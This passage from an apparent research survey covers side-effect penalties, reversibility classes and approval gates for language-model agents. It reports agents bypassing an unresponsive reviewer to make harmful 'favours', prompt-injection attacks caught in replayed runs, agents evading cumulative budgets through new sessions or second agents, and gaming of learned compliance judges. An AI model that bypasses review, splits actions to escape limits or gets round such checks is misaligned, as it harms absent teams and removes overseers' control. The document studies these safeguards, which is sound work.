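The evidence that using several estimates helps against this kind of selection comes from work on rewards. Ordinary Q-learning overestimates the value of actions because it keeps choosing the highest estimate. Sorstkins and colleagues summarise three remedies. Double Q-learning chooses an action with one estimate and evaluates it with another, TD3 uses a pair of estimates to limit overoptimism, and Maxmin Q-learning keeps several estimates and has improved results on a range of benchmarks. Sorstkins and colleagues add that such remedies take more computation and can make agents too cautious. Nobody seems to have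 run a comparable test on an impact penalty.

A designer who applies these remedies to AUP should calculate the penalty within each network and take the highest, because AUP's penalty is the absolute difference between two values. Taking the lowest value across networks, the usual caution about rewards, can erase that difference. Suppose one network gives the action a value of 10 and the no-op 6, while another gives 6 and 10. Each network alone implies a penalty of 4, but the lower value is 6 for both the action and the no-op, so the penalty calculated from those values is zero.

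Estimation errors can also make an agent do nothing. If the two values have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, an action with no effect gets an average penalty of 0.11, while the no-op always gets 0. This happens because the penalty uses the absolute difference between the values, so positive and negative errors don't cancel out. Using the highest estimate in an ensemble increases this bias. Better prediction doesn't fully solve the problem, since Lindner and colleagues expect the tendency towards inaction to be stronger in agents that can foresee the detailed consequences of their actions.

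Lindner and colleagues suggest treating a high penalty as a reason to ask the designer for feedback. An agent could also ask when its networks' estimates differ. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) takes a related approach, training a classifier to check whether the agent has reached an irreversible state. But asking works only if the agent detects a possible problem, and if a plan exploits an error that all the networks share, they will all rate it as safe.

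*RLVP* (2026) warns that if a learned model judges compliance, the system will game that model instead, and recommends penalties that a program can verify. This is sound advice for rules that someone can write down, but a program usually has nothing to check against for changes that nobody thought to list.

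## Measuring the changes made by language-model agents

A program can check much more of what happens in a computer system than in a room. Language-model agents act through tool calls, which are requests to other programs to edit a file, write to a database, send a message or change who has access to something. Version histories and database logs preserve much of the earlier state, so a designer can often compare the system before and after a call without training a network to estimate the difference. The no-op is not making the call. For an inaction baseline, the designer can keep a second copy of the system that the agent never touches.

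The record covers only part of the change, though.

| Action | What the record contains | How to undo it | What stays outside the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing a file | The old and new contents | Restore the old contents | Decisions people made from the new version |
| Writing to a database | The changed rows and their old values | Write the old values back | Programs that have already used the new values |
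| Changing permissions | Who had access, and when | Withdraw the access | Copies made in the meantime |
| Sending a message | The text, time and recipients | Nothing works once someone has read it | What the recipients now know |

A simple count of recorded changes would be a poor deviation measure. Suppose a user asks an agent to reformat 1,000 phone numbers, and the agent also deletes 40 old orders that have no backup. By this count, the requested change is 25 times as large as the accidental deletion. Most work on these agents therefore focuses on whether someone can undo a change rather than how large it is.

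### Which actions count?

Chen (2026), in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, defines a "side-effect-bearing action". The definition starts from a contract that names certain external parts of the state, such as ledgers, databases, messages to third parties, permissions and production systems. Call these parts $s^{\text{ext}}$. An action $a$ is side-effect-bearing if it meets two conditions:

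1. For at least one named part, the probabilities of the next state differ from those after a no-op:
$$P\left(s^{\text{ext}}_{t+1} \mid \text{do}(a)\right) \neq P\left(s^{\text{ext}}_{t+1} \mid \text{do}(\varnothing)\right).$$
2. The agent can't reverse the change by itself, freely and immediately, within time and cost limits set by the contract.

Sending an email meets both conditions. Editing a private file that the agent can easily restore meets only the first, and the agent's own reasoning meets neither. The term is broader than "side effect" as used in research on impact penalties, because it includes changes the user asked for, such as paying an invoice.

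The first condition is a stepwise baseline without rollouts, so it can miss delayed effects. If an agent schedules a deletion for midnight, no database row changes in the next step, so the scheduling call counts only if the contract also includes the list of scheduled jobs.

### A price for each action

Chen proposes that the agent pay a toll for each side-effect-bearing action before carrying it out. The baseline for the toll is a safe default fixed in advance. For sending an email the default is saving a draft, and for deleting a table it is logging the proposed deletion. The toll is

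$$c(a) = \rho(L^{a}) - \rho(L^{a_0}),$$

where $L^{a}$ is the final loss if the agent takes action $a$ and then follows a fixed policy, and $L^{a_0}$ is the same for the safe default. The function $\rho$ turns an uncertain loss into one number. Chen's standard choice is

$$\rho(L) = \frac{1}{\theta}\log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\theta L}\right],$$

which gives extra weight to large losses. In an invented example with $\theta = 0.05$ and a default that loses nothing, an email with a 1% chance of losing 100 has a toll of 18.1. An action with a 50% chance of losing 2 has a toll of only 1.02, although both lose 1 on average.

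The agent starts with a budget. Before each action, a gate estimates an upper limit on the toll and allows the action only if that estimate is within the remaining budget. Otherwise it blocks the action, substitutes the safe default or asks a person. If every estimate is at least as high as the true toll with probability $1-\delta$, the total true toll stays within the budget with at least that probability. An action that lowers the risk has a toll of zero and doesn't add to the budget, so the agent can't gain budget by undoing its earlier effects.

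Chen also deals with agents that split one large action into many small ones. Let $E$ be the total exposure so far, such as the money a company's agents have paid out this week. An action that adds $\Delta E$ receives a penalty of $\Phi(E + \Delta E) - \Phi(E)$. With $\Phi(E) = E^2/1000$ and starting from $E = 0$, a single payment of 1,000 receives a penalty of 1,000. Ten payments of 100 receive penalties of 10, 30, 50 and so on up to 190, which also add up to 1,000. This works only if the running total can't be reset. An agent that opens a new session or pays through a second agent may escape it, much as copies of the box robot did when each had its own budget.

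The paper proves these results but doesn't test them. Chen doesn't claim that tolls make an agent's behaviour better overall, since an agent with no safer substitute may refuse to act. The toll also requires someone to define the loss, so it can't replace a general measure of change.

### Can anyone undo it?

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, separate an agent's context, the text it has accumulated, from the state of the world. The agent can always cut its context back to an earlier point, but it can't always return the world to an earlier state. They define a task's reversibility ratio as the share of its tools that either change nothing or have an exact inverse, so a task where 9 of 12 tools qualify has a ratio of 0.75. They claim that, on average, at least a quarter of the actions in such a task will be costly or impossible to undo. That doesn't follow, because the ratio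 is based on which tools are available, not how often the agent uses them. An agent with a tool for sending email, for example, might never call it or might call it at every step.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) uses a finer scheme that sorts tool calls into five reversibility classes. The paper is a preprint in which Waghmare and Sufi evaluate their own product, a classifier.

| Class | Condition | Suggested policy |
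|---|---|---|
| R0 | Nothing changes outside the agent | Act |
| R1 | The agent can restore the exact earlier state, and no outsider has seen the change | Act, then notify |
| R2 | A further action leads to an acceptable state at a known, limited cost | Ask, or use an agreed budget |
| R3 | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
| R4 | Nobody can recall or make up for the effect | Never act without authorisation |

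Disclosure belongs in R4. Suppose an agent emails a customer list to the wrong person and then deletes the message from the sent folder. Every file may now be as it was before, so relative reachability calculated over the files would show no loss. But the agent can no longer reach the state in which the recipient had not seen the list, and restoring a backup would not change that. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small agents should know what their tools do*, similarly label sending an email "destructive", although it only adds a message to the mailbox.

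Waghmare and Sufi drafted their registry with help from AI. It assigns a class to each of 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools. Sufi then reviewed a sample of 150 tools, again with AI assistance, and rated 148 of them. Only 75 ratings matched the registry, while 67 were higher and 6 lower. The disagreement was worst in R1, the class for exactly restorable changes, which the suggested policy lets an agent make without asking. The registry put 31 of the sampled tools in this class, and Sufi agreed about only one. For 139 of the ratings, Sufi approved an AI's proposals in batches, so the review can't establish which set of labels is right, but it suggests that the definitions leave too much room for interpretation.

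The protocol has its own labels, which servers can use to mark a tool as read-only or destructive. For 481 tools, Waghmare and Sufi could compare these labels with the registry, and they found differences for 118. The protocol's labels can't express R2 because they contain nothing about compensation.

The undo procedures that Waghmare and Sufi actually ran provide more convincing evidence. In one test, an agent edited a file and then a person edited a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy erased that person's work in all four versions of the test. A three-way merge, which compares both edited versions with the original, removed only the agent's edit. When both edits affected the same line, the merge left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

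In these tests, the measured change also depends on the baseline. Restoring the saved copy returns the file to its starting state, so there is no change relative to that state. There is a change relative to what would have happened if the agent had done nothing since the start, because the colleague's paragraph would still exist.

In a harder database test, an agent created a table, someone added a row to it, and the agent then deleted the table. The database again matched its starting state, but the row was gone. A baseline of inaction from the start misses this loss, because without the agent there would have been no table to add the row to. A stepwise baseline detects it by comparing the deletion with leaving the table in place.

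Whether an undo works can also depend on details that a tool's name doesn't reveal. The usual command for undoing a commit in Git, a version-control system, restored the files but lost the markers of a merge in progress. Reopening a closed browser tab recovered an unsaved plain-text draft in the tested versions of Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. An unsaved draft in a rich-text editor came back empty in all three browsers.

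### Asking before irreversible calls

A run-time check intercepts a call after the model has proposed it. Waghmare and Sufi estimated the effect of such a check by replaying 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and counting the calls for which their gate would have required approval. The gate requires approval for any call classed as R2 to R4. Once the agent has read any data in a session, the gate also classes a call that could send data outside as R4, unless the destination is on an approved list.

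The runs came from two existing benchmarks, one of which includes attacks that plant instructions in the material an agent reads. The attack succeeded in 47 runs, and the researchers could link 29 of these to a particular action.

| When the gate asks | Requests in 1,209 ordinary runs | Attack actions caught, of 29 |
|---|---|---|
| High-severity actions only | 1,087 | 9 |
| Every write | 1,895 | 18 |
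| Reversibility classes with session rule | 1,904 | 29 |
| The same, with web visits treated as ordinary reads | 1,891 | 18 |

The classes hardly reduced the number of interruptions. When web visits were treated as ordinary reads, the gate triggered only four fewer approval requests than a rule that stops every write, and it caught the same number of attacks. The full gate caught 11 more, all because it treated a web visit as a way for data to leak out. Of the 770 ordinary runs that had succeeded, 119 would have finished without a request under the full gate, compared with 118 under the rule that stops every write. Nobody reran the agents with the gate in place, so the replay can't show whether people would have approved the right calls or how the agents would have responded to a refusal.

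Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, test a gate that looks for a way back before it allows a call. For each kind of work, a person writes down which tools undo which others and how completely. An exact inverse scores up to 1, and a compensating action, such as a cancellation with a fee, scores less. An irreversible effect or one outside the system scores 0. The gate searches these entries for a sequence that would undo the proposed calls, and the sequence gets the score of its weakest step:

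$$\phi(\pi) = \min_{u \in \pi} \phi(u).$$

A sequence of three calls whose inverses score 1, 0.99 and 0.81 gets the minimum, 0.81, which passes the threshold of 0.80. Adding a call with an irreversible effect lowers the score to 0, and the gate blocks the sequence. Taking the minimum prevents nine harmless steps from outweighing a disastrous one. But it also means a thousand cancellations that each incur a fee score the same as one, whereas Chen's tolls would add up.

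Kang and colleagues tested six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecom company, attempting 150 runs for each pairing of model and business. The gate raised the average task reward in 8 of the 18 pairings. On the airline tasks, it raised the reward for the four weaker models by 0.11 to 0.18 points and lowered it for the two stronger ones. On the shop tasks, it lowered the reward for five of the six models, by up to 0.24 points. There it most often blocked returns and exchanges of delivered goods, which customers may well have wanted.

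A further comparison makes it doubtful that searching for ways to undo changes produced the gains. Kang and colleagues restricted the gate to exact inverses for one model on the airline tasks. The airline list contains no exact inverses, so the gate blocked almost every change, but the reward still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full method. Kang and colleagues also acknowledge that task reward doesn't measure prevented harm. The gate never carries out the inverse actions it finds, and the undo tests by Waghmare and Sufi suggest that some of them would fail.

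### Penalties during training

Chen's tolls, the reversibility classes, POLAR and the adjustable penalty in Overman and Bayati's Calibrated Collective Oversight all leave the model unchanged. A penalty applied during training, by contrast, changes which calls the model proposes.

*RLVP* tests such a penalty. A fixed rule checks every command, and if a command is destructive, such as one that deletes a folder and everything in it, the training algorithm lowers the score of the tokens that make up that command. The agent is still rewarded for completing the task. As in GRPO, the training compares several attempts at the same task, so the task reward provides no training signal when every attempt fails. The penalty still provides one, because some failed attempts are more destructive than others.

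On TerminalBench, where an agent types commands into a real shell, the penalty reduced violations from 3.71 to 0.66 per episode, averaged over five training runs. The agent also issued about 13 productive commands per episode instead of 4, so it hadn't become passive. But the model was small and solved few tasks either way (9.7% with the penalty and 12.2% without), so the experiment doesn't show whether a capable agent would keep its abilities. In a separate test with the penalty but no task reward, task success fell to zero in every run. The penalty covers only the kinds of command its designers specified, so it is closer to a list of prohibitions than to a measure of change.

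Kovalenko and Redchych train small models in a simulated office where every tool comes with a declaration of its effects. A program can then check whether the agent asked before each destructive call, avoided repeating actions such as payments, and read each item before changing it. Training on good examples raised task success from 53% to 99% for one model. Adding penalties for bad examples brought no further improvement.

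This doesn't necessarily contradict *RLVP*, which penalized the agent's own actions during training, whereas Kovalenko and Redchych penalized examples prepared in advance. The habit of asking for confirmation carried over only partly to unfamiliar tools, which is more worrying. The models had learned to associate it with the tools' names rather than their effects, and adding the declarations to the tool descriptions helped only a little.

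### Favours that harm an absent team

Designers can also state a penalty in the agent's instructions, without training the model on it or blocking any calls. Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026), in *The Helpful Agent Problem*, tried this with pairs of agents working in a shared code repository. Each agent has its own task and can write only to its own files, but one needs a change to a file that belongs to the other. A reviewer is supposed to handle such changes but stops responding after two warm-up tasks. The file's owner can then make the change as a favour, bypassing review without breaking any access rule.

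Other teams depend on these files but have no agent present. In "trap" tasks, the obvious change breaks an absent team's service, although a careful alternative would work for everyone. In one case, the requester needed pages of 1,000 items, but the shared limit was 100. Raising that limit changed it for every service, and the careful alternative was to add a separate setting that left the other services unaffected. The researchers counted a favour as harmful if an absent team's tests failed and reversing only that favour fixed them. This is easy to check when the system's state is recorded, because a program can remove one edit and rerun the tests.

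Across four models, 43.7% of favours on trap tasks did harm. The rate ranged from almost zero for Claude Sonnet 5.5 to 75% for Gemini 3.7 Flash under one of the two warm-up conditions.

The penalty experiment used only GPT-6 Luna, in 20 sequences of ten trap tasks. The instructions already offered each agent 10 points for every one of its own tests that passed. Under the new version, both agents also lost 10 points for every failed test that belonged to an absent team, and they saw a running record of their losses. The researchers also tried reporting the damage to the agents without deducting points. One kind of report listed the failed tests and the edited files responsible, and the other gave the exact edit that caused each failure.

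| Condition | Tasks with a favour | Harmful share of favours | Tasks with a harmful favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 77.5% | 43.9% | 34% |
| Penalty | 70.5% | 24.1% | 17% |
| Report of failures | 82.5% | 25.5% | 21% |
| Report with exact cause | 87.0% | 20.7% | 18% |

The last column is the product of the other two. The penalty halved the number of harmful favours, from about 68 to 34 in 200 tasks, while harmless ones rose from about 87 to 107. So most of the improvement came from safer ways of helping rather than from helping less. But agents under the penalty also learned about the damage, and giving them that information without the deduction worked nearly as well. The deduction itself may have added little beyond making the agents somewhat less willing to help.

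In other experiments, the favours stopped entirely when agents were told to make only the changes their own task needed, but then the requester couldn't finish. The favours also stopped when the reviewer was kept available, and the requester passed 93% of its tests.

Like the method of Alamdari and colleagues, this penalty measures what happens to others. It works only if someone has written tests for the absent teams, and it counts only the damage those tests detect.

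### Changes outside the monitored system

Choudhury and colleagues cite an incident at OpenAI, in which agents coordinated without authorisation, as an example of unforeseen harm from agents acting together. OpenAI published its own account, *The Hugging Face Incident and the Road Ahead*, in August 2026.

Agents can also cause harm outside the systems that a designer monitors. If an agent in a test environment broke into another company's servers, a penalty on changes inside the environment would not count the damage. Chen's definition wouldn't cover it either, unless the contract named outside companies' systems. Blocking every connection to an unapproved destination doesn't require predicting what an agent might damage there, but it works only if the agent has no way around the block.
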